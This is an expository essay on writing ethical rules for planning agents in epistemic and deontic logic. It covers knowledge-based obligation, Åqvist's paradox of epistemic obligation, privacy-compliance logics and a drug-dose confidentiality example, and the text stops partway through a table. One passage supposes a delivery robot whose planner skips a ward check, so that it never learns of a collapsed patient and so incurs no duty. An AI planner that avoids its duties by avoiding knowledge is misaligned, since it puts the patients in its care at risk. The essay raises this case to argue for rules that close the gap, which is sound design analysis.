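# Ethical rules in epistemic logic for planning agents

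## Knowledge, obligation and planning in formal logic

Ethical rules for planning agents are conditions that a planner's choice of actions must respect. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the current state of the world to a goal. An ordinary planner returns any sequence that reaches the goal, or the most efficient one, whether or not it hurts someone. To distinguish harmful plans from harmless ones, some researchers write moral rules as logical formulas about what the agent knows, intends and ought to do. A program can check these formulas, and writing them makes researchers decide matters that everyday wording leaves open, such as whether "do not harm the patient" covers harm that nobody could have foreseen.

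The formulas draw on epistemic logic (the logic of knowledge), deontic logic (the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition) and the theory of planning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) traces the formal study of knowledge to work that the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951, and the encyclopedia's *Deontic Logic* (2006) places him at the centre of deontic logic's emergence in the same year. Even so, *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) finds that systematic work joining the two logics is still limited, with a few notable exceptions.

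### What an agent knows

Epistemic logic adds an operator K_i to propositional logic, and K_i p reads "agent i knows that p". The operator is defined using possible worlds. A possible world is one complete way the facts under discussion could be, so two yes-or-no facts give four worlds. An agent's information rules out some worlds, and the agent knows whatever is true in all the worlds that remain. Jaakko Hintikka first set out this account explicitly in 1962.

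The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Zoe, who wants to feed the hens but only if there is no dog in the yard. She cannot see the yard. She can hear the hen, which clucks all the time, and the dog never barks. Two worlds are left open for her:

- w1: there is a hen and a dog.
- w2: there is a hen and no dog. This is the actual world.

(The encyclopedia draws two more worlds, without a hen, but Zoe's hearing rules both of them out.) An accessibility relation R_i records what agent i cannot tell apart: w R_i w' means that when the agent is in w, the world might be w' for all the agent knows. Zoe's relation links w1 and w2 in both directions, and links each world to itself. The truth condition for knowledge is then:

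K_i p is true at w if and only if p is true at every world w' such that w R_i w'.

At w2 Zoe knows that there is a hen, since both worlds contain one. There is no dog at w2, but she does not know this, because w1 contains a dog. So the hens go hungry even though the yard is safe. The knowledge operator can also apply to statements about knowledge. At w2 Zoe knows that she knows there is a hen, and she knows that she does not know whether there is a dog, because both statements about her knowledge are also true at w1.

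Zoe's relation is an equivalence relation: it is reflexive (every world reaches itself), symmetric (if w reaches w', then w' reaches w) and transitive (two steps can always be made in one). The logic of all models with such relations goes by the name S5. These are its laws for knowledge:

- K_i(p → q) → (K_i p → K_i q). An agent that knows an implication, and knows its first half, knows its second half.
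- K_i p → p. Whatever an agent knows is true.
- K_i p → K_i K_i p. An agent that knows something knows that it knows it.
- ¬K_i p → K_i ¬K_i p. An agent that does not know something knows that it doesn't.

Under a further rule, every agent knows every theorem. Together with the first law, this makes agents perfect logicians, which no person or machine is. A second text titled *Epistemic Logic* describes one response, which is to read K_i as the knowledge of an idealised agent with unlimited logical ability.

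The last law on the list is the one most open to doubt for a machine. *Logic 2*, a text on modal logic, argues against symmetry by comparing people who know that they have hands with a brain in a vat that has the same experiences. The brain cannot rule out the world with hands, but the people can rule out the vat, so accessibility runs only one way. The brain does not know that it has hands, since it has none, and it is unaware of not knowing. Similarly, a robot whose distance sensor has jammed on "road clear" does not know that the road is clear and is unaware of not knowing. Cignarale nonetheless uses S5 for knowledge. This is reasonable for an agent whose designer has listed exactly what its sensors can and cannot distinguish, but it requires an assumption about the hardware as well as about logic.

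All of this describes one frozen moment; dynamic epistemic logic adds operators for events, such as announcements, that change what agents know.

### What ought to be the case

Standard deontic logic reuses the same machinery with a different relation. For each world w there is a set of ideal worlds, in which everything obligatory at w holds. O p reads "it ought to be that p", and it is true at w if and only if p is true in all the worlds that are ideal from the standpoint of w. Permission and prohibition follow by definition:

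- P p (p is permissible) means ¬O¬p: p is true in at least one ideal world.
- F p (p is forbidden) means O¬p: p is true in no ideal world.

People break their obligations, so the actual world need not be among the ideal ones, and O p → p is not a law. The logic requires only that there always be at least one ideal world. O p and O¬p can therefore never both be true, since p and ¬p would both have to hold in that world. Anyone who thinks that real moral dilemmas exist, where a person is obligated to do each of two incompatible things, has to reject or revise this part of the logic.

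Another principle of the system causes trouble often enough to need a name, the inheritance rule:

If p entails q, then O p entails O q.

If p ought to be true, it is true in every ideal world. If p also entails q, then q is true in every ideal world, so q ought to be true as well. This rule looks right in ordinary cases. For example, if a nurse ought to give an injection with a clean needle, she ought to give an injection. But p also entails "p or q" for any q, so a duty to post a letter yields a duty to post it or burn it. This is Ross's paradox, one of several puzzles that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* lists under this rule. The problem is worse when someone ought to know something, because knowledge entails truth.

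The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* also describes a second way to define the ideal worlds. This approach orders worlds as better or worse, assumes that some world is always at least as good as every other, and calls the best worlds ideal. O p is then true when p holds in all the best worlds. The resulting logic is the same, but the ordering, unlike a bare set of ideal worlds, also shows how the non-ideal worlds compare with each other, which an agent needs to know when it cannot reach an ideal world.

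Neither version represents who acts or what they do, so "It ought to be that the patient is treated" leaves open who is responsible for the treatment and which action would fulfil the obligation. Planning adds a representation of the actions.

### What a planner does

In classical planning a state is a list of the simple facts that are true, and any fact missing from the list counts as false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can carry it out, and effects, which are the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. Everything else stays as it was. If s is a state and a is an action whose preconditions hold in s, the next state is

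Result(s, a) = (s − Del(a)) ∪ Add(a),

where Del(a) and Add(a) are the facts that the action deletes and adds. A goal is a condition on states, and a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state satisfying the goal.

Russell (2010), in *Classical Planning*, gives an air cargo problem with three kinds of action: load, fly and unload. Two packages must swap places between San Francisco and New York, which takes six steps. A simpler version with one package and one plane is enough to show how the problem works. Its goal is to get the package to New York.

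| Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (initial state) | | Package in San Francisco; plane in San Francisco |
| Load the package | Package and plane both in San Francisco | Package inside plane; plane in San Francisco |
| Fly to New York | Plane in San Francisco | Package inside plane; plane in New York |
| Unload the package | Package inside plane; plane in New York | Package in New York; plane in New York |

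While a package is on a plane, it has no location of its own in the model. The basic planning language cannot state that everything inside a plane moves with it, so the modeller deletes the package's location on loading and adds a new one on unloading. Moral rules will have a similar limitation. A rule can only mention facts that the modeller has written into the states, so it cannot cover a harm that nobody wrote down.

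Russell restricts classical planning to single-agent settings that are fully observable, deterministic and static. Under full observability there is only one world the agent might be in, so K_i p is equivalent to p and epistemic logic adds nothing. If the agent does not know which of the two cities the package is in, there are two possible worlds, and the preconditions for loading in San Francisco hold in only one. The agent then needs either a plan that works in both worlds or a sensing action, which changes only what the agent knows. Planning formalisms differ in how they handle this. The situation calculus, for example, treats a situation as a history of actions in a first-order language.

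### Excluding plans and ranking them

A moral rule can exclude some plans that reach the goal, or it can rank plans so that the planner prefers some to others. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel give an example of each in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*. They assign a number to every action and every fact, positive for morally good and negative for morally bad. Their deontological rule forbids a plan if any action in it has a negative number. Their utilitarian rule adds up the numbers of the facts in the final state, and permits a plan only if no reachable state has a higher total.

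A program can apply the deontological rule by reading through the plan once. To apply the utilitarian rule, it has to know what else the agent could have brought about, which is a much larger problem. The deontological rule can exclude every plan and leave the agent with none, whereas the utilitarian rule always ranks at least one of finitely many plans highest, even if all of them are terrible. This resembles the contrast between the two ways of defining O p, one using a fixed set of acceptable worlds and the other an ordering with the best worlds at the top. A designer can combine the rules by first excluding plans and then ranking those that remain.

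Judging a plan requires considering what the agent knows and intends, as well as the outcome. *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation*, by Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan, describes a physician, Uma, who is about to inject a patient with the drug that has the better track record for his condition. She does not know that he is allergic to it. Given all the facts, she ought to use the other drug (the objective ought), but given what she knows, she ought to use this one (the subjective ought). Someone who gave the same injection knowing of the allergy would be doing something quite different. Intention makes a similar difference between two cases that Lindner and colleagues model. In one, a bystander diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it kills one person. In the other, someone pushes a big man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley. In both cases one person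 dies and five live, yet many people judge the two acts very differently. The man on the footbridge is harmed on purpose, as the means of saving the others, while the death on the side track is a side effect. A rule that only counts deaths in the final state cannot express this difference. The doctrine of double effect is based on it, and holds that one may sometimes allow harm as a side effect of a good end but may not use harm as a means.

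### What the reasoning costs

Richer rules are harder to compute with. Computer scientists sort problems by how the work grows with the size of the input, and a few of their terms will recur:

- P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.
- NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check that quickly.
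- co-NP is the class of problems in which every "no" answer has such a proof.
- PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, however long it takes.
- A problem is undecidable if no program can answer every instance of it correctly and always stop.

A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class. Researchers suspect, but have not proved, that PSPACE-complete problems are much harder than any problem in NP.

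Planning is computationally hard even without ethical rules, because the number of states doubles with each extra yes-or-no fact. Russell gives an example with 10 airports, 50 planes and 200 packages, where the goal is to move 20 packages from one airport to another. A person sees at once that the 20 packages can be loaded onto one plane, flown to the other airport and unloaded. That takes 41 steps, with about 2,000 possible actions at each, so a blind search would face some 2,000^41 nodes. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in general. (STRIPS is an early planning language from 1971.) According to *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026), this holds even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects, but nobody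 yet knows whether the problem is in NP when actions are limited to one of each. If the language has function symbols, there are infinitely many states, and a program can confirm that a solvable problem has a plan but may run forever on an unsolvable one.

These are worst cases, and planning in particular domains can be much easier. Russell notes that in the air cargo world, finding some plan is in P, while finding a shortest one is NP-complete. A moral rule can remove that advantage if it requires the best plan when any decent plan would have been enough. Planning with knowledge adds further difficulties.

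The first cases concern knowledge: a doctor who has not heard that her neighbour is ill, duties to know and limits on who may know, a bet on a hidden coin, the trapped miners, and a self-driving car that can look before it swerves. The next cases concern intention and whole plans, with double effect encoded in a theorem prover, the trolley cases, and a ranking of plans by the values they violate. The last topic is how much computation all of this takes.

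## A doctor who has not been told that her neighbour is ill

Whether someone has a duty to help can depend on whether the news has reached them. Pacuit and colleagues built a logic around this dependence, starting from four cases:

- Uma is a physician and her neighbour Sam is ill. Nobody has told her, so she has no obligation (as yet) to treat him.
- Sam's daughter Ann comes to Uma's house and tells her. Uma now has an obligation to treat Sam, or perhaps to call an ambulance or a specialist.
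- Mary, a patient in St. Gibson's hospital, is having a heart attack. The hospital cannot plead ignorance, because it has an obligation to be aware of her condition at all times.
- Uma, as described earlier, is about to give the usual drug to a patient whose allergy she does not know about. Nurse Rebecca knows about both the allergy and the injection, so she has an obligation to tell Uma and suggest the other drug.

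Sam is equally ill before and after Ann's visit. Uma's duty changes only because her information does. To represent this, a logic has to track time, who has observed what, and which actions belong to whom.

### Histories and local views

A global history H is a sequence of events, one for each tick of a shared clock, and H_t is its first t events. The modeller fixes a protocol, which is the set of all global histories that could happen, and lists the events that each agent can observe. An agent's local history is the global history with c, a bare clock tick, in place of every event the agent cannot observe.

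Sam's case needs three events besides the clock tick, and each can happen at most once:

- v: Sam vomits. Sam and Ann observe this.
- m: Ann tells Uma. Ann and Uma observe this.
- r: Uma treats Sam, or offers to. All three observe this.

If these events happen in the order v, m, r, Uma's local history is c, m, r and Sam's is v, c, r. Two global histories are indistinguishable for agent i at time t, written H_t ~_i H'_t, if they give i the same local history. This is an equivalence relation, so the S5 laws hold for knowledge, with the histories in the protocol as the possible worlds.

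After the first tick, Uma cannot distinguish a history that began with v from one in which nothing happened.

The authors assume that agents never forget anything and always know the time, mainly to keep the exposition simple. The protocol matters more. It contains no history in which m happens without an earlier v, which amounts to assuming that Ann is honest. So when Uma observes m, she learns that v happened, although she never saw it. She could not draw this conclusion if the protocol allowed Ann to lie.

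### Good actions

An action is an event that one particular agent can perform. Given a finite history H_t, a(H_t) is the set of continuations in which the agent performs action a, which can mean either at the next step or at some later point. Another assumption is that agents always know which actions they can perform. Someone who is unsure whether the power is on knows that she can flip the light switch but not that she can turn on the light, so only flipping the switch counts as an action.

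Every infinite history has a value, which is a real number, and all agents share the same values. Only the order of the values matters. Pacuit and colleagues leave the choice of values to "an ethicist (or perhaps a court)". Let Best(H_t) be the set of continuations of H_t with the highest value. Then:

- G(a), read "a is good", is true at H, t if and only if Best(H_t) ⊆ a(H_t). In other words, every best continuation contains a.
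- Agent i has a knowledge-based obligation to perform a if and only if a is an action that only i can perform and K_i G(a) is true.

So the action a has to be good in every history the agent cannot rule out, judged separately in each one. The paper's example about exercise shows why. Suppose everyone, rich or poor, is better off exercising, but being rich and lazy is better than being poor and fit. Someone who doesn't know whether she is rich should still exercise, even though some outcomes of laziness are better than some outcomes of exercise.

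The definition of G(a) is also strict in requiring an action to occur in every best continuation. If treating Sam and calling an ambulance would be equally good, some best continuations lack the treatment and others lack the call, so Uma has no duty to do either. The model of her case avoids this problem because it leaves out the ambulance. Helen Kwong raises a related doubt in her 2010 slides on the paper, suggesting that agents should perhaps be free to choose a slightly less good action that does no harm, and that it may be more appropriate to oblige them only to avoid what they know to be bad.

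### Before and after Ann speaks

The values for Sam's case depend on whether he is ill and whether Uma treats him. If he is well, her offer of treatment only embarrasses her.

| | Uma never treats Sam | Uma treats Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Sam is ill | 0 | 1 |
| Sam is well | 2 | 1 |

(The proof in the paper prints 1 and 2 in the first row, which conflicts with the values stipulated earlier. Kwong's slides have 0 and 1. The order within the row is the same either way.)

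Suppose that Sam has vomited and Ann has not yet spoken. Then:

1. Uma's local history contains only clock ticks, which fits histories in which Sam is ill and histories in which he is well.
2. In the histories where he is ill, the best continuations have value 1 and all of them contain r. G(r) is true there, and one of these is the actual history.
3. In the histories where he is well, the best continuations have value 2 and none of them contains r. G(r) is false there.
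4. G(r) is therefore false in some history that Uma cannot rule out, so K_u G(r) is false and she has no obligation to treat Sam.

Now Ann speaks. Every history in the protocol that contains m also contains an earlier v, so the histories in which Sam is well drop out. G(r) is true in all that remain, and Uma has an obligation to treat Sam. Let "sick" be true from the moment Sam vomits until Uma treats him, and let ⟨r⟩⊤ mean that r can be performed. The authors show that two formulas hold throughout the model:

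- (K_u sick ∧ ⟨r⟩⊤) → K_u G(r)
- ¬K_u sick → ¬K_u G(r)

These values do not penalise delay, so treating Sam next week has the same value as treating him now. The derivation therefore works only if "performing r" means performing it eventually, and the resulting duty has no deadline. To make Uma hurry, a modeller has to make the value fall with each tick.

Ann has a duty to tell Uma only if every best continuation contains m. But the table gives value 1 to any history in which Uma treats an ill Sam, including one in which she happens to drop by and offer. The duty therefore needs a further assumption, which the paper calls common knowledge of ethicality. Each agent's own preferences match the shared values, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. From this the paper derives that Ann knows that Uma will treat Sam if and only if Uma knows he is ill. Treatment then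 requires Ann's message, and K_a G(m) follows. If Ann had good reason to believe that Uma would do nothing even when told, she would have no duty to tell her.

Pacuit and colleagues build this assumption into the protocol by leaving out every history in which Uma knows that Sam is ill and fails to treat him. As a result, the model cannot describe a doctor who learns from Ann that Sam is ill and still stays at home. They suggest that a more ambitious analysis would start from a larger protocol and use the assumption to remove histories from it.

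### Duties that new information can cancel

Learning can create a knowledge-based obligation but cannot remove one, as Pacuit also points out in *Knowledge in strategic situations*. K_i G(a) is true when G(a) holds in every history the agent cannot rule out. Information removes histories from that set, so if G(a) held in all of them before, it holds in all that remain.

This makes the allergy case hard to describe. Uma seems to have a duty to give the usual drug until Rebecca speaks. But under the definition above, she never had that duty, because she could not rule out an allergy and so did not know that giving the drug was good. By this standard, few doctors would ever have a duty to give anyone a drug.

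The authors solve this by ranking histories by plausibility. They arrange the protocol in nested sets called spheres, with the most plausible histories in the innermost one. Agent i justifiably believes p, written B_i p, if p holds in every history that is compatible with what i has seen and lies in the smallest sphere containing any such history. Justified belief obeys the same introspection laws as knowledge, but it can be false. Agent i has a default obligation to perform a if and only if only i can perform a and B_i G(a) is true.

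Before Rebecca speaks, the patient has no allergy in the histories Uma considers most plausible. Giving the usual drug is good in those histories, so Uma has a default obligation to give it. Rebecca's message rules them out. In the most plausible histories that remain, the patient has an allergy and giving the other drug is good, so Uma now has a default obligation to give that drug instead. Rebecca has a duty to speak because she knows that Uma has a default obligation to give the wrong drug, K_b B_u G(give the usual drug), and knows that telling her is good.

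Just before the message, giving the other drug is good, yet Uma has a default obligation to give the usual one. This is close to the contrast between the objective and the subjective ought. But the spheres only rank histories and don't assign them probabilities. If the modeller places the allergy outside the innermost sphere, Uma's default obligation is to give the usual drug, however deadly the allergy would be.

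### The neighbours of Kitty Genovese

Pacuit and colleagues apply default obligation to a real killing. Early on 13 March 1964, a man stabbed Catherine "Kitty" Genovese to death in Kew Gardens, Queens, New York. Pacuit and colleagues rely on the familiar account, in which at least 38 people saw or heard some of the attack and about 35 minutes passed before anyone called the police.

On their account, each neighbour knew that somebody called in the best histories, but in some of these the caller was somebody else. So B_i G(i calls) was not true for any neighbour i. One neighbour, Mr Koshkin, wanted to phone, and his wife told him that there must have been 30 calls already. The authors take her to mean that he had no default obligation. Similarly, a man who sees a boy drowning has a default obligation to help if he is alone on the beach, but not if he is among 50 people. They add that the neighbours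 had an obligation as a group, although the paper's formal language cannot express this because every action in it belongs to a single agent.

I think most of the work here is done by the tie between callers, which is the ambulance problem again.

Even if every neighbour knew for certain that nobody had called yet, another neighbour would still call next in some of the best continuations, so nobody would have a duty. The authors' own contrasting example has the same structure. A child starts to cry in a waiting room while her mother is in the bathroom, and someone usually steps in because everyone can see that nobody else has. Yet they accept that nobody there has a default obligation either, so the definition cannot explain why people act in the waiting room and not on the street. Kwong notes in his slides that the model is not enough if the value falls the later someone calls. With such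 a penalty, and with the model's assumption that only one agent can act at a time, a neighbour would have a duty to call on his turn unless he believed that someone already had, which fits Mrs Koshkin's remark better.

The story has not held up well. According to Old Kew Gardens, a local history site, the New York Times seems to have got the figure of 38 from the police commissioner, who mentioned it to the paper's metropolitan editor over lunch. Manning, Levine and Collins, in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, searched archive material and found no evidence that there were 38 witnesses, that witnesses observed the murder, or that they remained inactive. The Wilson Quarterly's *Kitty Genovese, Revised* reports that perhaps seven people saw something of an attack and that someone called the police after the first of two. The second attack happened in a foyer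 at the back of a building, where Genovese had stumbled, out of view and earshot of nearly all potential witnesses. PBS Wisconsin's *A Twist to the Kitty Genovese Case* reports that two neighbours called. Some neighbours did fail to help. In a 2016 statement quoted by All That's Interesting, the Times called its original report "flawed" but maintained that some neighbours had ignored cries for help.

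Uma's first case fits most of the neighbours better than the crowded beach does. They did not know what was happening, which is enough for the logic to assign them no duty. The analysis of shared responsibility can apply only to the few who understood that someone was being attacked.

### Conditional duties that knowledge triggers

*How Knowledge Triggers Obligation* (Grossi, Kooi and colleagues, 2021) returns to Uma with a model built from possible worlds instead of histories. Its basic formula is ⊙_i(p | q), read "if i knows that q, then p ought to be the case". It is true if p holds in all the best worlds among those that i cannot rule out and where q is true.

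A fixed list of formulas determines which worlds are better. In Sam's case, the list contains "Sam is not ill" and the weaker "if Sam is ill, he is treated". One world is at least as good as another if it satisfies every formula on the list that the other satisfies. Worlds where Sam is well are therefore best, followed by those where he is ill and treated, then those where he is ill and untreated.

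Before Uma hears anything, the best worlds open to her are ones where Sam is well, and he need not be treated in those. She has no unconditional obligation, but ⊙_u(treated | ill) is already true. In this version Ann shouts the news in the street, which removes every world where Sam is well. In the best worlds that remain he is treated, so Uma now has an unconditional obligation, written ⊙_u(treated | ⊤), where ⊤ is a condition that always holds. Grossi and colleagues call the general law behind this epistemic detachment:

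(⊙_i(p | q) ∧ K_i q) → ⊙_i(p | ⊤)

So the duty exists in conditional form from the beginning, and learning that the condition holds makes it unconditional.

These obligations can also lapse without any spheres. In another of their scenarios, Driss has promised to be at a party on time and sees a car accident on the way. His obligation to keep the promise gives way to an obligation to save the people in the car. This happens because the operator depends only on the best worlds still open, and when an event removes or changes those worlds, others become the best. Some obligations, called "safe", survive any true information.

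The paper's example of a president during a world war shows a drawback of looking only at the best open worlds. Her country is already involved, but she does not know this. In the best worlds open to her, it is not involved, so she has an unconditional obligation to keep it out of a war it is already in. The operator also does not specify who should act. Its subscript records whose knowledge counts, so a passing baker who hears Ann shout gets the same formula as Uma, ⊙(treated | ⊤). Pacuit and colleagues avoid this by tying each obligation to an action that only one agent can perform.

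In return, Grossi and colleagues get a complete set of axioms for any fixed list by translating each statement of obligation into one about knowledge. Pacuit and colleagues left finding axioms for their logic as an open problem. They also noted that if agents have perfect memory and a shared clock, adding an operator for common knowledge would rule out a complete axiomatisation by any mechanical procedure.

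### Escaping a duty by not looking

If a duty requires knowledge, an agent can apparently avoid the duty by avoiding the knowledge. Suppose Uma's doorbell rings. The caller might be a salesman or Ann with bad news, but Uma wants a quiet evening and does not open the door. She never observes m, so ¬K_u sick stays true, and by the second formula above she has no obligation to treat Sam.

Under this definition, Uma has no duty to open the door, even though opening it would not lower the best value she can achieve. Suppose we add an action x, opening the door, and Ann can tell Uma the news only if Uma does x. In the histories where Sam is ill, every best continuation contains x, so G(x) is true. In the histories where he is well, the best continuations have value 2 whether or not she opens the door. Some of them lack x, so G(x) is false. Uma cannot rule out that Sam is well, so K_u G(x) is false.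 In general, the definition requires finding out to be uniquely best in every history the agent cannot rule out, and it rarely is in histories where there is nothing to find.

Pacuit and colleagues do not discuss this objection directly, but three parts of their paper bear on it. The first is the duty of others to inform, which covers a doctor who is ignorant by accident but does much less about one who hides. G(m) can be true only if Ann can perform m, so when Uma keeps the door shut, she ends Ann's duty to tell her and also prevents her own duty to treat.

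Default obligation covers more cases. If Uma has seen Ann running up the path in tears, Sam may be ill in all of the most plausible histories. Then B_u G(x) is true, and Uma has a default obligation to open the door. Default obligation thus applies to an agent who already has good reason to believe the bad news and refuses to confirm it, but not to one who thinks the bad news is a real possibility, though not the most plausible one, however much is at stake.

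The third is the hospital, which "cannot plead ignorance". This answers the objection directly, because the hospital's duty is to know. But the authors leave the case out of their formal analysis and say only that the hospital must set up procedures so that its staff always know whom it is good to treat.

They could also point out that G(r) is true all along, so there is a sense in which Uma ought to treat Sam. But this would be equally true if Uma had been asleep when the bell rang. The two histories contain different events, but the logic has no formula for blame that would distinguish the two cases.

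A repair should not require everyone to find out everything. Carbonell (2013), in *What We Know and What We Owe*, agrees that knowledge triggers obligations, and infers that the choices that shape what we know also shape what morality can demand of us. She argues that this does not create an earlier obligation to get the relevant education, so someone who never studies medicine has not wrongly avoided a doctor's duties. She also cites a contrasting case from the philosopher Holly Smith, in which a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen, unaware of a risk of blindness that the doctor ought to have known about.

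The objection has practical consequences for a planner. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route through a ward and would have a duty to stop if it knew a patient there had collapsed. One plan includes a sensing action that checks the ward, and the other goes through without checking. If the rule forbids only plans that breach a knowledge-based obligation, it allows the plan without the check. That plan also has fewer actions, so a planner that minimises the number of actions will choose it. Blocking it requires a rule like the hospital's, which makes checking the ward a duty in itself.

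## Duties to know and rules about who may know

A rule like the hospital's makes it somebody's duty to know something. The obvious way to write such a duty is O K_i p, "it ought to be that agent i knows that p". In 1967 Lennart Åqvist showed that in standard deontic logic this formula implies O p, "it ought to be that p", because an agent can only know what is true. The implication is unacceptable when p is something bad, such as a fire that a guard has a duty to know about.

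### The guard and the robbery

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation (Åqvist 1967)* presents the problem through Jones, a bank guard. A robbery is under way at his bank, and he ought to know about it. Let r be "there is a robbery" and let K_j stand for Jones's knowledge:

1. O K_j r. Jones ought to know that there is a robbery (premise).
2. K_j r → r. Whatever Jones knows is true (law of knowledge).
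3. O K_j r → O r. This follows from line 2 by the inheritance rule.
4. O r. This follows from lines 1 and 3.

So the inheritance rule, applied at line 3, leads to the unwanted conclusion that there ought to be a robbery. Line 1 means that in every ideal world, Jones knows of a robbery. He cannot know of a robbery that isn't happening, so every ideal world contains one. Adding the sensible premise O¬r, that there ought not to be a robbery, gives a contradiction.

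Making the duty conditional does not help, because r → O K_j r and the fact that there is a robbery still give us line 1. The same derivation works for any bad event that someone is responsible for noticing, such as a fire or a heart attack.

### Repairing the derivation

One repair is to give up the inheritance rule. This blocks line 3, but also inferences we want to keep. For example, we need the rule to infer that Jones ought to know that there is a crime from the fact that he ought to know that there is a robbery. The rule also follows from the definition of O in terms of ideal worlds, so anyone who drops it needs a new definition. It would be better to block only the step from knowledge to fact and keep the steps from one piece of knowledge to another.

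*A Dynamic Logic for Privacy Compliance* (Aucher, Boella and van der Torre, 2011) does this through grammar. It follows the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, who separated circumstances, which describe how things are, from "practitions", which are what obligations are about. "Freud cures Anna O" is a circumstance when it stands alone, but a practition in "it is obligatory that Freud cure Anna O". In the paper's basic language, only statements about what an agent knows, and combinations of such statements, can follow O. O K_j r is therefore a formula and O r is not, so line 3 cannot be written, but Jones still ought to know that there is a crime.

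The truth conditions have not changed, however, so O K_j r still requires a robbery in every ideal world. The language cannot express that there ought to be a robbery, or that there ought not to be one, because O r and O¬r are both ungrammatical. An extension in the paper's appendix adds practitions for ordinary actions and requires the ideal worlds to agree with the actual world on all circumstances. The ideal worlds then represent the best response to a robbery that is already happening, so it is no longer strange that they all contain one.

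Another repair changes what Jones has to know. Hulstijn, in *Need to Know*, replaces knowledge that something is so with knowledge of the answer to a question. For a yes-or-no question, the duty becomes a duty to know whether:

O(K_j r ∨ K_j ¬r)

The only obligation that follows about the robbery is O(r ∨ ¬r), which is harmless. This also describes the guard's job better, since a guard ought to know when there is no robbery.

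However, adding O¬r, the rule that there ought to be no robbery, causes a problem. No ideal world then contains a robbery, and Jones knows in every ideal world whether there is one, so he knows in every ideal world that there is none. It follows that O K_j ¬r, meaning that Jones ought to know that there is no robbery, even while one is taking place. We can avoid this by testing the content of the duty, K_j r ∨ K_j ¬r, in the actual world. There is a robbery there, so Jones can meet the duty only by knowing about it. Aucher and colleagues call this kind of test behavioural compliance, and their language can express duties to know whether something is true. I would therefore combine the two repairs by using a duty to know whether there is a robbery, allowing only knowledge after O, and testing the duty against the actual facts.

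### What the hospital has to know

In the St. Gibson's case from Pacuit and colleagues, let a be "Mary is having a heart attack" and let K_h stand for the hospital's knowledge. Written as O K_h a, the duty would imply that Mary ought to have a heart attack. The combined repair gives a condition to test instead:

K_h a ∨ K_h ¬a, now and at every later moment.

Whether the hospital meets this condition depends on which histories are possible. Suppose that every heart attack immediately sets off an alarm that the staff hear. Then when there is no alarm, they know that Mary is not having an attack. But suppose instead that there is also a possible history in which the monitor has failed unnoticed and Mary has an attack. Then the staff can't tell from silence whether she is having one, so the hospital breaches its duty even on days when she is well. This seems right, because a ward that leaves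 its monitors unplugged is negligent even if nobody falls ill.

That ward would satisfy the weaker rule a → K_h a ("if Mary has an attack, the hospital knows") on every day without an attack. But if the weaker rule has to hold in every possible history, it is equivalent to the stronger one. Suppose Mary is well and the hospital cannot rule out an attack. In the history with the attack, the hospital cannot rule out that she is well, so it does not know about the attack and the weaker rule fails.

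Under the corresponding rule, the delivery robot must know whether a patient has collapsed before it drives through the ward. The short plan without the sensing action breaks this rule even if no one has collapsed. The designer still has to list the conditions the robot must know about.

### Checking a message before sending it

Privacy rules limit what someone may know. Aucher and colleagues model a Sender, such as a database, and a Recipient who learns about its contents only from the Sender. The Sender never lies.

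Deciding which messages to forbid is harder than building a filter to block them, because a request can identify a person without naming them. For example, someone could ask for everyone born in Amsterdam on a certain date who drives a blue Mercedes and has a spouse from Paris. Aucher and colleagues therefore state what the Recipient may know and let a program work out which messages are safe. Each rule has the form i → O_s α or i → P_s α, where i is a condition and α concerns the Recipient's knowledge. For example, O_s ¬K_r a means that the Sender must keep the Recipient from knowing the address a.

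To check a message ψ, the program does the following:

1. It checks that ψ is true.
2. It removes the worlds where ψ is false from those that the Recipient cannot rule out.
3. It checks whether the new situation complies with the policy. If it does, the Sender may send ψ.

In symbols, P_s(Send ψ) ↔ (ψ ∧ [Send ψ]Comp), where [Send ψ] means "after the Sender sends ψ" and Comp means that the situation complies.

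Their main example is a server that records which websites its users visit and replaces the users' names with numbers. One file, c, links names to numbers, and another, e, links numbers to websites. The Recipient may know either file but may not know who visited what (v), and c and e together entail v. The Sender may therefore send either file first, but sending the other afterwards would breach the policy. If the Recipient could work out c from h, the function that generated the numbers, the same policy check would block sending h after e, without a separate rule about h.

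Balbiani and Seban's logic of permitted announcements (2011) attaches permission to the announcements themselves. An earlier version, written with van Ditmarsch, has a formula P(ψ, φ), read "after the announcement of ψ, it is permitted to say φ". Aucher and colleagues object that any privacy policy here is only implicit in the list of permitted announcements, and that what people know plays little part in it. For the website files, the modeller has to specify that c is forbidden after e and e after c, and then do the same for h. But the approach suits rules about speech itself. For example, a limit on the listener's knowledge cannot express a rule that a doctor may not discuss a patient even with someone who already knows everything.

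### A nurse, a dose and a diagnosis

Suppose that an assistant program has to tell a nurse what dose of a drug to give, but she may not learn the patient's diagnosis. The drug treats two conditions, G and H, and this patient has H and reduced kidney function. The nurse knows the dosing table:

| | Normal kidneys | Reduced kidney function |
|---|---|---|
| Condition G | 10 mg | 5 mg |
| Condition H | 20 mg | 10 mg |

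She knows nothing else about the patient, so four worlds are open to her. Let X_0 be this set, and let X_t be the set that remains after t messages. The confidentiality rule is that she must never know whether the patient has H:

¬K_n H ∧ ¬K_n ¬H at every step, which means that each X_t contains a world with G and a world with H.

The goal is for her to know what the dose is, so all worlds in the last set must agree on the dose. This follows Hulstijn's approach of requiring an answer to a question. A duty to know that the dose is 10 mg would imply that the dose ought to be 10 mg.

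A helpful assistant might send the kidney result first, to explain the dose. Compare that plan with one that sends only the dose:

| Worlds open to the nurse | Kidney result, then dose | Dose only |
|---|---|---|
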